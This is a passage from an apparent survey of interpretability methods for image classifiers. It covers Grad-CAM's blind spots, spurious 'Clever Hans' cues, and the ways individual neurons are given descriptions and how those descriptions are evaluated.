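This part of the loss comes from Grad-CAM's formula and is easy to undo. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes SplitCAM, a variant of LayerCAM without the ReLU. SplitCAM is for networks rewritten as two streams whose difference gives the original activations. Grad-CAM with reversed gradients would also mark the bottom left corner, with a value of 2.

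Neither change would help with the original network 3, where the positive and negative contributions in that corner cancelled to exactly zero before the ReLU. This can happen in any heatmap that sums over neurons. To show the cancelled evidence, we would have to add up the positive and negative contributions separately, which gives 4, 2 / 3, 0 for the class and 0, 0 / 3, 0 against it.

Achtibat and colleagues found an example of this in a version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. Several neurons in one layer respond to buttons, and their feature maps partly overlap on the same photograph. On a picture of a remote control, two neurons for round buttons contributed positively to "remote control", while a neuron for typical keyboard layouts contributed negatively. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were almost exactly reversed. The network seems to use small differences between these neurons to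 separate the two classes. A single heatmap would show only the net result over the buttons and hide the opposing contributions that decided the label.

### Redundant neurons

Grad-CAM computes its neuron weights from gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes in activation. Suppose the class score is min(1, a₁ + a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of two neurons, and both equal 1. The sum is 2, so the score stays at its maximum of 1 when either activation changes slightly. Both gradients are therefore zero, which makes both neuron weights zero and the heatmap blank, even though setting both activations to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0.

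The example follows one in Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. They use it to criticize both gradients and methods that remove one component at a time. If only one neuron is set to zero, the other keeps the score at 1. Ablation-CAM measures how much the score changes when one neuron is set to zero, so it would also give both neurons a weight of zero. If removing both neurons changes the top-ranked class, DD-CAM would keep one and discard the other, and its heatmap would show only half of the evidence.

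Shrikumar and colleagues describe two remedies, integrated gradients and their own method, DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients raises both activations together from 0 to 1 and averages the gradients along the way. The gradients are 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, so each neuron gets 0.5. DeepLIFT compares the activations with a reference state, here zero. The score rises by 1 while the activations rise by 2 in total, so DeepLIFT also gives each neuron 0.5.

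These values restore the missing evidence but don't show that the neurons are redundant, because a network that averages the two activations gets the same values.

| Class score | Score when both equal 1 | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Score without one neuron | Score without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a₁ + a₂) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

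To distinguish the two networks, we have to remove the neurons both separately and together. With 512 neurons there are 130,816 pairs, and larger groups may also be redundant.

Gradients can miss opposing evidence in a similar way. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, describe a system that estimates the risk of a heart attack. Chest pain raises the estimate, and pain that gets worse with breathing lowers it. They model this as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is 1 if the patient has chest pain and x₂ is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing. When both are 1, the value inside the ReLU is −0.1, so the output and both gradients are zero. Gradient methods then rate both symptoms as irrelevant, even though the output would be 0.9 without the second. Integrated gradients doesn't help, because the value inside the ReLU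 is negative along the whole path.

Dejl and colleagues found that in multilayer perceptrons (networks with only fully connected layers), gradient methods miss conflicts of this kind in an average of 49% of neurons. It is unclear how common such conflicts are in convolutional image networks.

Both problems come from Grad-CAM's use of gradients, and they depend on what follows the chosen layer. In VGG-16, contributions can saturate or cancel in the fully connected layers, but in a standard ResNet, this kind of redundancy cannot arise between the last feature maps and the raw score.

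### Other images and earlier layers

Even a list of every neuron's contribution to one prediction would describe only one image. It wouldn't show what else activates those neurons. An inactive neuron would have a contribution of zero, even if it responds to something whose absence affected the label.

Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph that a version of VGG-16 labelled "safe". The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the centre, where there was a watermark. Several neurons contributed strongly there, including neuron 361 in one of the later layers, which responds to the thin white strokes of written characters. The researchers then set the 20 most relevant neurons in this area to zero, one after another, and the results indicated that the watermark helped the network but wasn't decisive for the label.

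They then searched the dataset for other images where neuron 361 contributed to the prediction. It also responded to watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, so one unwanted cue affected many classes. But in pictures of pumas it responded to the whiskers, and in pictures of spiderwebs to the web. Achtibat and colleagues warn that deleting the neuron, which might seem reasonable to someone who saw only the photograph of the safe, could damage the classes that use it legitimately.

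A heatmap also doesn't show how earlier layers produced a neuron's activation. Running Grad-CAM at an earlier layer gives a different heatmap for the class but doesn't connect earlier neurons to later ones. This gap arises because Grad-CAM targets the class score and adds up the neurons. Showing which other inputs activate a neuron, by contrast, is impossible for any method that looks at only one input.

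### Reading off the neurons' contributions

Grad-CAM calculates one weight per neuron before it adds up the feature maps, so anyone who runs it can keep those weights. Multiplying each feature map by its weight gives a separate heatmap for each neuron. In network 3, these heatmaps show that A added 3 in the bottom left corner and B removed it.

Ranking neurons by their Grad-CAM weights identifies the neurons and recovers the evidence against the class, without any further passes through the network. It can't recover the redundant neurons, because their weights are zero, and averaging the gradients introduces errors into the ranking. The ranking also doesn't name what each neuron detects. Neuron-level analysis can supply those names, so that the ranking can become an explanation in words.

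*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* demonstrates a display of this kind for GoogLeNet. It multiplies each activation by its gradient, adds up the results for each channel and represents the channels that contributed most by synthetic images that activate them. The article acknowledges that totals per channel lose the positions, just as ordinary heatmaps lose the channels, and that hundreds of channels are too many to inspect. It therefore combines channels that act together into a small number of groups. But the groups are specific to one image and have to be recomputed for the next, which gives up the main advantage of studying neurons, that the same neuron recurs in every image. The article uses GoogLeNet because its neurons seem unusually meaningful, so the display may work less well on other networks.

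Achtibat and colleagues tested whether information about neurons helps people. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with this border and judged whether it had affected the prediction. One type of explanation combined heatmaps for individual neurons with example images for each.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
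|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps and examples for neurons | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

With Grad-CAM, participants often noticed that the border mattered, but when it didn't, they were barely better than chance at saying so. They did much better in both cases with the explanations that included neurons, though they rated those the least clear. The study can't separate the effect of the individual heatmaps from that of the example images. Participants also knew about the border in advance, so the results don't show that neurons would help people find a fault they don't suspect.

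### Choosing an internal neuron as the target

Grad-CAM's target can also be a neuron inside the network. A researcher adds up the neuron's feature map, takes the gradient of that total with respect to an earlier layer and applies the usual formula. This gives a heatmap of what activated the neuron in this photograph and a weight for every neuron in the earlier layer.

Achtibat and colleagues did something similar with their own method, which traces relevance backwards instead of averaging gradients. On a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, they traced a neuron they call "animal on branch" to neurons in earlier layers. Some responded to horizontal wood and knobby brown surfaces, others to colourful feathers and threads. That label would have been hard to guess from a heatmap of the bird.

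A heatmap for an internal neuron shows some of how that neuron came to activate, which an ordinary heatmap leaves out, but only for one image. Achtibat and colleagues note that different paths through the network could activate the same neuron, so the explanation might differ for another image. The researcher also has to choose the neuron first, and the heatmap doesn't show whether that neuron affected the class score.

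The target can also be a concept that a person would name. *CE-FAM* (2025) keeps Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but applies it to concept predictions instead of class predictions. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) splits a ResNet-34's activations into named components such as "pointy ears", each with its own heatmap, and covers 500 ImageNet classes. These heatmaps mark where the activations resemble the concept. They don't show whether the concept mattered to the class, which the paper tests by removing and restoring concepts.

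ConEx, by Elisha and colleagues, combines both kinds of information. For each concept, it averages the network's activations over image segments that contain the concept and subtracts the average for segments that contain other concepts. It uses the differences as neuron weights in the same weighted sum and ReLU as Grad-CAM, then multiplies the map by the relevance of each position to the class.

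ConEx recovers content in words, but only words on its list. A language model proposes attributes for each class, and ConEx keeps those that occur often and together cover the object well. This filter could easily exclude a watermark beside the object, even though a user would want to find it. ConEx also measures a concept's importance by blanking out the region where it appears. If "red" and "round" occupy the same region, blanking it removes both, so content again can't be separated from location.

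### Clustering heatmaps over a dataset

Another way to go beyond a single image is to compute heatmaps for thousands of images and look for patterns among them. Averaging the heatmaps is not very informative. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, point out that a network may recognise one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails or bow, but the average heatmap for ships highlights the centre of the picture.

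Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and clusters them by similarity. It then checks how clearly the clusters separate, and a person inspects the few that stand out.

The best-known result concerns a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007. It was a Fisher vector model, an older design that isn't a neural network. For pictures of horses, SpRAy found four clusters:

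- heatmaps that marked a horse and rider
- heatmaps that marked hurdles and other equipment for riding
- heatmaps that marked a source tag on upright pictures
- heatmaps that marked a source tag on wide pictures

The source tag was a line of text near the edge of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut off the tag, the prediction "horse" weakened greatly, and when they added it to a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely affected a neural network trained on the same data. They call reliance on such cues "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

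The neural network had a different fault. Its input had to be square, so software padded the pictures at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy revealed a cluster of heatmaps that highlighted these borders, and changing the padding strongly affected the output. Researchers had earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. This is good evidence that analysing heatmaps as a collection can expose a fault that people miss when they look at them one by one. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score to the method for how well the clusters separate, which helps researchers decide which classes to inspect first.

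Clustering heatmaps shows how often a pattern recurs, but it can't restore the information each heatmap has lost. The source tag formed two clusters, although it was the same cue, because it appeared in different places on upright and wide pictures. Different cues can also fall into one cluster, which is harder to notice. If a network recognises some dogs by their eyes and others by the fur around them, the heatmaps may all mark the face and be grouped together. A cue that moves around the image might not form a cluster at all. Even a clear cluster doesn't identify the neurons involved, so it can't show whether one of them also responds to a puma's whiskers, as neuron 361 does.

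## How neurons are given descriptions

Achtibat and colleagues named neurons by looking at the images that activated them and deciding what those images had in common. Almost all neuron descriptions start from the same kind of evidence. Since 2017, researchers have increasingly automated the rest of the work, and software can now label a whole layer in minutes.

### Images that activate a neuron

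The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a set of probing images through the network, reduce the neuron's feature map for each image to one number, such as its average or maximum, and sort the images by that number. A person then inspects the top ten or so. The highest values in each feature map show roughly which part of the image activated the neuron.

These top-activating images can mislead in two ways. If every dog with a visible snout in the probing images also wears a collar, the top images can't show which of the two the neuron responds to. The top images also cover only the neuron's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% for neurons that were easy to describe. Images from the top 0.1% mostly fitted the neuron's description, but many from the top 1% and 5% showed different things, partly because the probing images contain few examples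 of any one object. If 0.2% of them show a violin, at least four fifths of a violin neuron's top 1% must show something else.

Feature visualization addresses the snout and collar problem by creating an image instead of searching for one. The software starts with random noise and computes the gradient of the neuron's activation, taken over its whole feature map, with respect to every pixel. It then changes each pixel slightly to increase the activation, and repeats both steps many times. A collar should appear in the result only if it activates the neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that compares versions of this technique, describes it as separating the causes of a neuron's behaviour from things that merely correlate with those causes.

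Without restrictions, the procedure produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything in a photograph. Researchers therefore constrain the image. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also suppresses real edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. They can also use a separate image generator to produce the picture. This gives the most realistic results but makes it hard to tell what came from the neuron and what from the generator.

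A synthesised image also usually shows only one thing that activates the neuron. For a neuron in GoogLeNet, *Feature Visualization* shows an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. The article then synthesises several images at once, with an objective that favours differences between them. Some of these have no eyes and one has upward curves, but all have the texture of fur. The top-activating photographs broadly support the reading that the neuron detects this texture, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. Another neuron in the same network responds to cats, foxes and cars, so not every neuron has a single theme.

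With either kind of image, a person still has to name what the neuron responds to. This is slow for a layer of 512 neurons and produces no score for comparing networks.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the person's judgement with a comparison against labelled pixels. It merged five existing datasets into one called Broden, which labels objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for one on a black cat's leg. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

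The method has four steps:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the neuron's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image by bilinear interpolation, as Grad-CAM does, and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. Compare the active pixels with the pixels of every labelled concept, and score the overlap by intersection over union.

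For neuron k and concept c, the score is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where Mₖ(x) is the set of active pixels in image x and L꜀(x) is the set of pixels with the concept's label. The sums run over the whole dataset, except for images that have no labels of the concept's type. Bau and colleagues count the neuron as a detector of the concept if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest score.

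Suppose a neuron has 1,000 active pixels, the concept "dog" covers 4,000 pixels, and 400 pixels belong to both. The union contains 1,000 + 4,000 − 400 = 4,600 pixels, so the score is 400/4,600, or 0.087. That is more than twice the cut-off, so the neuron gets the label "dog". Yet 60% of its active area lies outside dogs, and 90% of the dog pixels don't activate it above the threshold. If the neuron and the concept still covered 1,000 and 4,000 pixels, 193 shared pixels would be enough to pass, and 81% of the active area would then lie outside the concept.

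The cut-off can also be too strict. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label, and a neuron is active on only about 0.5% of the pixels. If black covered 20% of the dataset, a neuron whose active pixels were all black would score about 0.5/20, or 0.025, which is below the cut-off of 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. The cut-off is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence that a particular neuron detects dogs and little else.

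Bau and colleagues also asked whether it makes sense to label single neurons, since earlier work had found random combinations of neurons just as meaningful. They took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and used a rotation to replace their activations with 256 random mixtures. The rotation loses no information, so a network that reverses it classifies images exactly as before. But the number of different concepts they found with Network Dissection fell by 80%, which showed that single neurons in this network matched Broden's concepts far better than arbitrary mixtures did. *Feature Visualization* likewise reports that random combinations often look meaningful, but less often than single neurons.

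Researchers can use the scores to study properties of a whole network that a heatmap of one photograph cannot show. In AlexNet, the scores confirmed the shift from colours and textures in early layers to objects and parts in later ones. Networks trained on scenes contained more distinct concepts than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because a scene consists of many objects. A network trained to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of concepts without making the network less accurate.

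Network Dissection can only assign labels that are in Broden. It gave the label "crosswalk" to a neuron that people described as "horizontal lines", and "chequered" to one that people described as "windows". Human raters accepted 71% of its labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where many neurons respond to simple patterns that Broden has no label for.

### Logical combinations of labels

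A single label is often too narrow or too broad to describe a neuron. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps Network Dissection's active pixels and score, but combines the labels into formulas with AND, OR and NOT.

In the "dog" example, suppose the label "cat" covers another 2,000 pixels, and the neuron is active on 300 of them. "Dog OR cat" then overlaps with the neuron's active pixels on 700 pixels, the union grows to 6,300, and the score rises from 0.087 to 0.111. Suppose instead that 2,000 of the 4,000 dog pixels are black and the neuron is active on none of them. "Dog AND NOT black" still has an overlap of 400 pixels, but the union shrinks to 2,600, and the score rises to 0.154.

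There are far too many formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas use beam search, which extends each of the ten best formulas so far with every available label, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a maximum length. For the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average score rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was inevitable, because a search for longer formulas includes the shorter ones and has many more chances to find a good match. A score of 0.099 is still low. If a formula and a neuron's active area covered the same number of pixels, only 18% of each would overlap.

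The formulas can still correct a misleading label. Network Dissection labels neuron 106 in this network "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The ten-label formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields, and scores 0.17. The neuron responds to sports fields in general, with an exception that a one-word label could not express.

Some formulas still need a person to interpret them. Mu and Andreas read "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails, which have no label in the Broden dataset. They inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated things.

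Later work addresses two other weaknesses. Beam search can miss the best formula, because a good combination may begin with a label that scores badly alone. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) breaks the score into parts that let the search rule out formulas safely and guarantee finding the best one. The formulas also describe only the neuron's highest activations, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, cluster the activations into several ranges and search for a formula for each.

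All these versions depend on images that people have labelled pixel by pixel. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, adds that the original compositional method mainly suits convolutional neurons, because it compares areas of the image. The vocabulary also stays fixed, however complex the formulas become.

### MILAN: captions learned from people

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues avoid the fixed vocabulary by training MILAN, a captioning model for neurons. MILAN represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, each masked to show only the regions where the neuron's activation is in its top 1%.

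Ordinary captioning datasets describe one whole image at a time, so Hernandez and colleagues collected their own. For each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, they showed the masked images to three online workers, who each described what the visible regions had in common. They then trained two models on these 60,000 descriptions. One estimates how likely a person is to describe a given set of regions with a certain phrase, and the other estimates how likely people are to use that phrase regardless of the neuron.

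MILAN chooses the description d with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where E is the neuron's set of masked images, p(d | E) comes from the first model, p(d) comes from the second, and λ is 0.2. The second term favours specific descriptions over phrases that people use all the time. This table uses invented probabilities for the neuron that responds to grass near animals.

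| Description | Probability for this neuron | Probability for any neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.10 | 0.05 | −1.70 |
| Patches of grass near animals | 0.04 | 0.0001 | −1.38 |

The first model alone would score "animals" highest. With the second term, the longer description scores higher because people rarely use it for other neurons. Hernandez and colleagues keep λ small because a large value penalises common words such as "the" so heavily that the descriptions stop being fluent. They also score only 50 candidate descriptions, to all of which the first model assigns high probability.

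MILAN can describe things that Broden has no label for, such as splashes of water. On networks left out of its training data, MILAN's descriptions matched the human annotators' more closely than Network Dissection's did. The comparison somewhat favours MILAN, because it learned to write in the annotators' style, while Network Dissection gives one-word labels.

MILAN sometimes misdescribes unfamiliar content, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. It can also give a vague description, such as "similar color patterns", or describe the surroundings instead of the visible region. Extending it to very different images, such as medical scans, would probably require new human descriptions.

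### CLIP-Dissect: matching neurons to words

CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, labels neurons using CLIP, an existing model trained on a very large number of images paired with text. The method needs no pixel labels or human descriptions of neurons. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and its training makes these lists similar when the text fits the image. Given any set of probing images and any list of candidate words, CLIP-Dissect labels a neuron in three steps.

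The first step uses only CLIP, which scores how well each candidate word fits each probing image. The scores form a table with one row per image and one column per word. Second, the software runs the probing images through the network under study and records the neuron's average activation for each image. Third, it compares this list of activations with each column of the table and picks the word whose column matches best.

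If a neuron's activations on four images are 9, 8, 0 and 0, a word that fits the first two images and not the others should win. The obvious way to compare the lists is cosine similarity, which measures how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It works badly here, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng's preferred measure, SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), uses only the images at the top:

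$$\text{sim}(t,k) = \sum_x \log\bigl(1 + m_k(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here p(t | x) is the probability CLIP assigns to the word t for image x when choosing among all the candidate words, and mₖ(x) is the confidence that image x counts as an example for neuron k. This confidence falls steadily from 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most to 0.97 for the 100th-ranked image, and is 0 for all others.

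The sum therefore measures how well the word fits the top 100 images taken together. An image with an mₖ(x) of 0 adds log 1, which is zero. If mₖ(x) were exactly 1, the image would add the full log p(t | x), and one odd image that CLIP scored as a very poor fit could rule out a good word. The expression inside the logarithm can't fall below 0.03 for the 100th image, where mₖ(x) is 0.97, or below 0.002 for the top image, so a mismatch in 100th place lowers the sum less than a mismatch at the top.

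The second part of the formula has the same purpose as in MILAN, but it doesn't require training a model. CLIP-Dissect estimates p(t) by averaging how well the word fits the top images of each neuron in the layer, so a word such as "photo", which may fit all of them, loses its advantage. In these experiments, λ is 1.

To test the labels, Oikarinen and Weng used the network's final layer, where the correct description of each output is the name of its class. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates, SoftWPMI found the exact name for 95.0% of a ResNet-50's outputs, compared with 15.9% for cosine similarity. With the 20,000 most common English words as candidates, an exact match was often impossible, so they used two text models, CLIP's own and MPNet, to measure how similar the label and the class name were in meaning. A score of 1 means that the model treats the two texts as identical.

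| Method | Similarity to the class name (CLIP) | Similarity to the class name (MPNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.790 | 0.526 |

CLIP-Dissect's lead is larger in the comparison based on MPNet than in the one based on CLIP, which might favour CLIP-Dissect because the method chooses its words with CLIP. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage in this test because Broden lacks ImageNet's class names. A second test removed that problem by using a ResNet-18 trained on the scene dataset Places365 and only the 267 of the dataset's 365 classes whose names appear in Broden. Both methods used Broden's images and list of labels, but only Network Dissection also used the labelled pixels. CLIP-Dissect named 58.05% of the classes correctly, and Network Dissection 43.82%.

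Neurons inside the network have no correct description to compare with, so two evaluators judged whether CLIP-Dissect's description of each neuron matched its ten top-activating images. They did this for 500 random neurons, drawn from five layers of each of the two networks. A "yes" counted as 1, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0. The average was 0.655, which Oikarinen and Weng describe as a good match for 65.5% of the neurons, although some of that score comes from "maybe" answers. The average was above 0.8 in the first layer of both networks and fell to 0.41 in one of ResNet-18's later layers.

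CLIP-Dissect labelled all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in about 4 minutes. MILAN took 55 minutes, Network Dissection more than 4 hours and the compositional method more than 14 hours.

CLIP-Dissect gains speed by averaging each feature map into one number, but this discards location, so it has difficulty distinguishing a simple pattern from the objects that usually show it. It labelled a neuron that probably detects stripes as "zebra" and one that probably detects blue as "underwater". It missed a neuron for white backgrounds completely. It also depends on CLIP performing well on the subject, which Oikarinen and Weng doubt for specialised material such as astronomical images.

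### LINE: proposing labels and testing them

CLIP-Dissect can only choose words from a supplied list, and it never checks whether its choice activates the neuron. Describe-and-Dissect (2025) removes the word list. An image captioning model describes crops from the top-activating images, a language model summarises the captions into possible labels, and an image generator produces images from those labels. The process runs once per neuron.

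*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a neuron's label in a loop, so that the neuron's response to one label can influence the next proposal. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, the five whose photographs activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. In each round, the language model Llama 3.1 8B reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL then makes five pictures of it, varying the camera angle and lighting. The label's score is the neuron's average activation when the network under study processes these pictures.

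After ten rounds, the language model generates one broader label to summarise the three best labels, and this label goes through the same test. LINE returns the label with the highest score. The table shows part of the process for neuron 1255 in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365.

| Round | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | Barbell | 0.62 |
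| 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The language model first guessed that the common factor was flat surfaces. A low score ruled this out, and the next proposal, "weightlifting", activated the neuron more than any other label on the list. But "weightlifting" doesn't explain why pictures of pool tables had the second-highest score. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the loop tends to follow the strongest theme and miss others. It also used three of its ten rounds to repeat labels already on the scoreboard.

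On average, LINE gave 25% of the neurons a final label that wasn't among the initial class names. The *CoSy* benchmark generates new pictures of each label and measures how often they activate the neuron more than random photographs do. LINE averaged 0.95 on this benchmark and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.84, where 0.5 would be chance.

This comparison favours LINE, which selects its labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron and uses the same image generator as the benchmark. With a different generator, LINE's average was 0.93. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how well each label predicts the neuron's activations on ordinary photographs instead of generated pictures. The average correlation was 0.047 for LINE, 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. A version of LINE that skipped the loop and kept the best initial class name reached 0.045, so the loop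 added almost nothing on photographs.

Like feature visualization, LINE creates images that activate a neuron strongly. But it changes the image's text prompt instead of its pixels, so it needs the neuron's activations but no gradients. The image generator has to be able to draw the concept. It had trouble with the abstract phrase "weighted axis", and Zaigrajew and colleagues expect similar problems with medical and satellite images.

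### What a description claims

The same label can rest on quite different evidence, depending on the method that produced it.

| Method | Evidence for the label | Source of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Positions in the top 0.5% of activations | Labels in Broden |
| Compositional explanations | The same positions | Formulas made from those labels |
| MILAN | Regions of the top 15 images | A model trained on human descriptions |
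| CLIP-Dissect | The top 100 images as wholes | Any list of words |
| LINE | Five generated pictures per label | A language model |

Every neuron description refers to a pattern across a set of probing images. When Network Dissection labels a neuron "dog", it means that the places in the Broden images where the neuron is most active overlap with dogs more than with any other labelled concept. The same neuron could get a different label with other images or other candidate words.

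A neuron's label can also be correct when nobody could confirm it by looking at the images behind it. Oikarinen and Weng ran CLIP-Dissect with probing images from CIFAR-100, which contains no birds, and it still named the correct species for 22 of a ResNet-50's 59 bird classes. One was the little blue heron, for which the top images included dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP apparently picked up a resemblance between these pictures and the bird's name.

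Explaining one decision requires different evidence than describing a neuron does. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog", and the "dog" neuron from the Network Dissection example is strongly active. Only 40% of that neuron's active pixels in the probing images were on dogs, so here it may be responding to something else, such as a rug. Its feature map for the photograph would show where it is active, but its effect on the class score depends on the later layers.

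A neuron's label may not describe the activations that mattered to a decision. Network Dissection bases the label on the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations, which on average is about one of the 196 positions in a 14 × 14 feature map per probing image. A network with average pooling uses all 196 positions to compute the class score, so much of the neuron's contribution can come from moderate activations, which may be responses to something other than what the label names.

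## Testing neuron descriptions and what neurons do

Saying that a network recognised a dog with its "snout neuron" makes two claims. One is that the description is accurate, so the neuron responds to snouts and little else. The other is that the output would have been different without that neuron. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a neuron could respond only to snouts while later layers multiply its activation by zero, and a neuron that nobody can describe could determine the label.

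### Why the top images flatter a description

The most common way to test a neuron description's accuracy is to show people the images that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect this way. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this test measures only recall, here the share of the neuron's active images that contain the concept. It leaves out images that contain the concept but don't activate the neuron. Precision, the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron, includes those images but doesn't account for activations that the description doesn't explain.

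The table shows scores for four descriptions of the "pet" neuron from the background section. This neuron is active for two dogs and a cat but not for three other animals.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall, and a rater who sees only the three active pictures can't tell that it is too broad. Precision can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Only intersection over union gives the right description, "pet", a higher score than all the others.

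### Scoring a description on all the images

A better test treats the description as a prediction. For each probing image, a person or a model records whether the concept is present, or how likely it is to be. The score measures how well these records match the neuron's activations. Correlation, for example, is high if the neuron activates strongly on images that contain the concept and weakly on all others. Oikarinen and colleagues add that the probing images should be different from the ones used to produce the description.

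They tested 18 such scores with two sanity checks. Both start from the correct concept for a neuron and damage its labels. The first removes half of the labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The second doubles the number of labels by adding new ones to random images, which imitates a description that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often some of the scores fell by more than 0.001, averaged over neurons from several vision and language models.

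| Score | Labels removed | Labels added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

To pass, a score had to fall more than 90% of the time in both checks, including when they were run on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. The five scores that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and two that combine precision with recall (the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve).

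Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 images, and the concept is present on exactly those 10. If 10 other images are wrongly labeled with the concept, half of the concept's labels are wrong, and intersection over union drops from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy, the share of images on which the label and the neuron agree, drops only to 0.999, because they still agree on the other 9,980 images.

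Correlation fails when researchers calculate it on a sample that is half top-activating images and half random ones. With so many top images in the sample, it behaves much like recall. Language-model researchers have often sampled this way to save work.

Inverse AUC measures how often images with the concept activate the neuron more than other images do. The *CoSy* benchmark uses this score with generated images. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that tests based on generated images inevitably favour narrow descriptions, because nobody has checked which of the other images also contain the concept. For example, LINE's label "weightlifting" can score well even though pool tables also activate the neuron.

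*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), describes a neuron in a VGG-16 scene classifier that was labeled "airplane" with an intersection over union of 9.0%. The researchers then used its activation alone to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where chance is 50%. This is good evidence that the neuron responds to airplanes, although the training labels did not include them. It is much weaker evidence that the neuron responds only to airplanes, because the accuracy would barely change if it also responded to three or four of the other classes.

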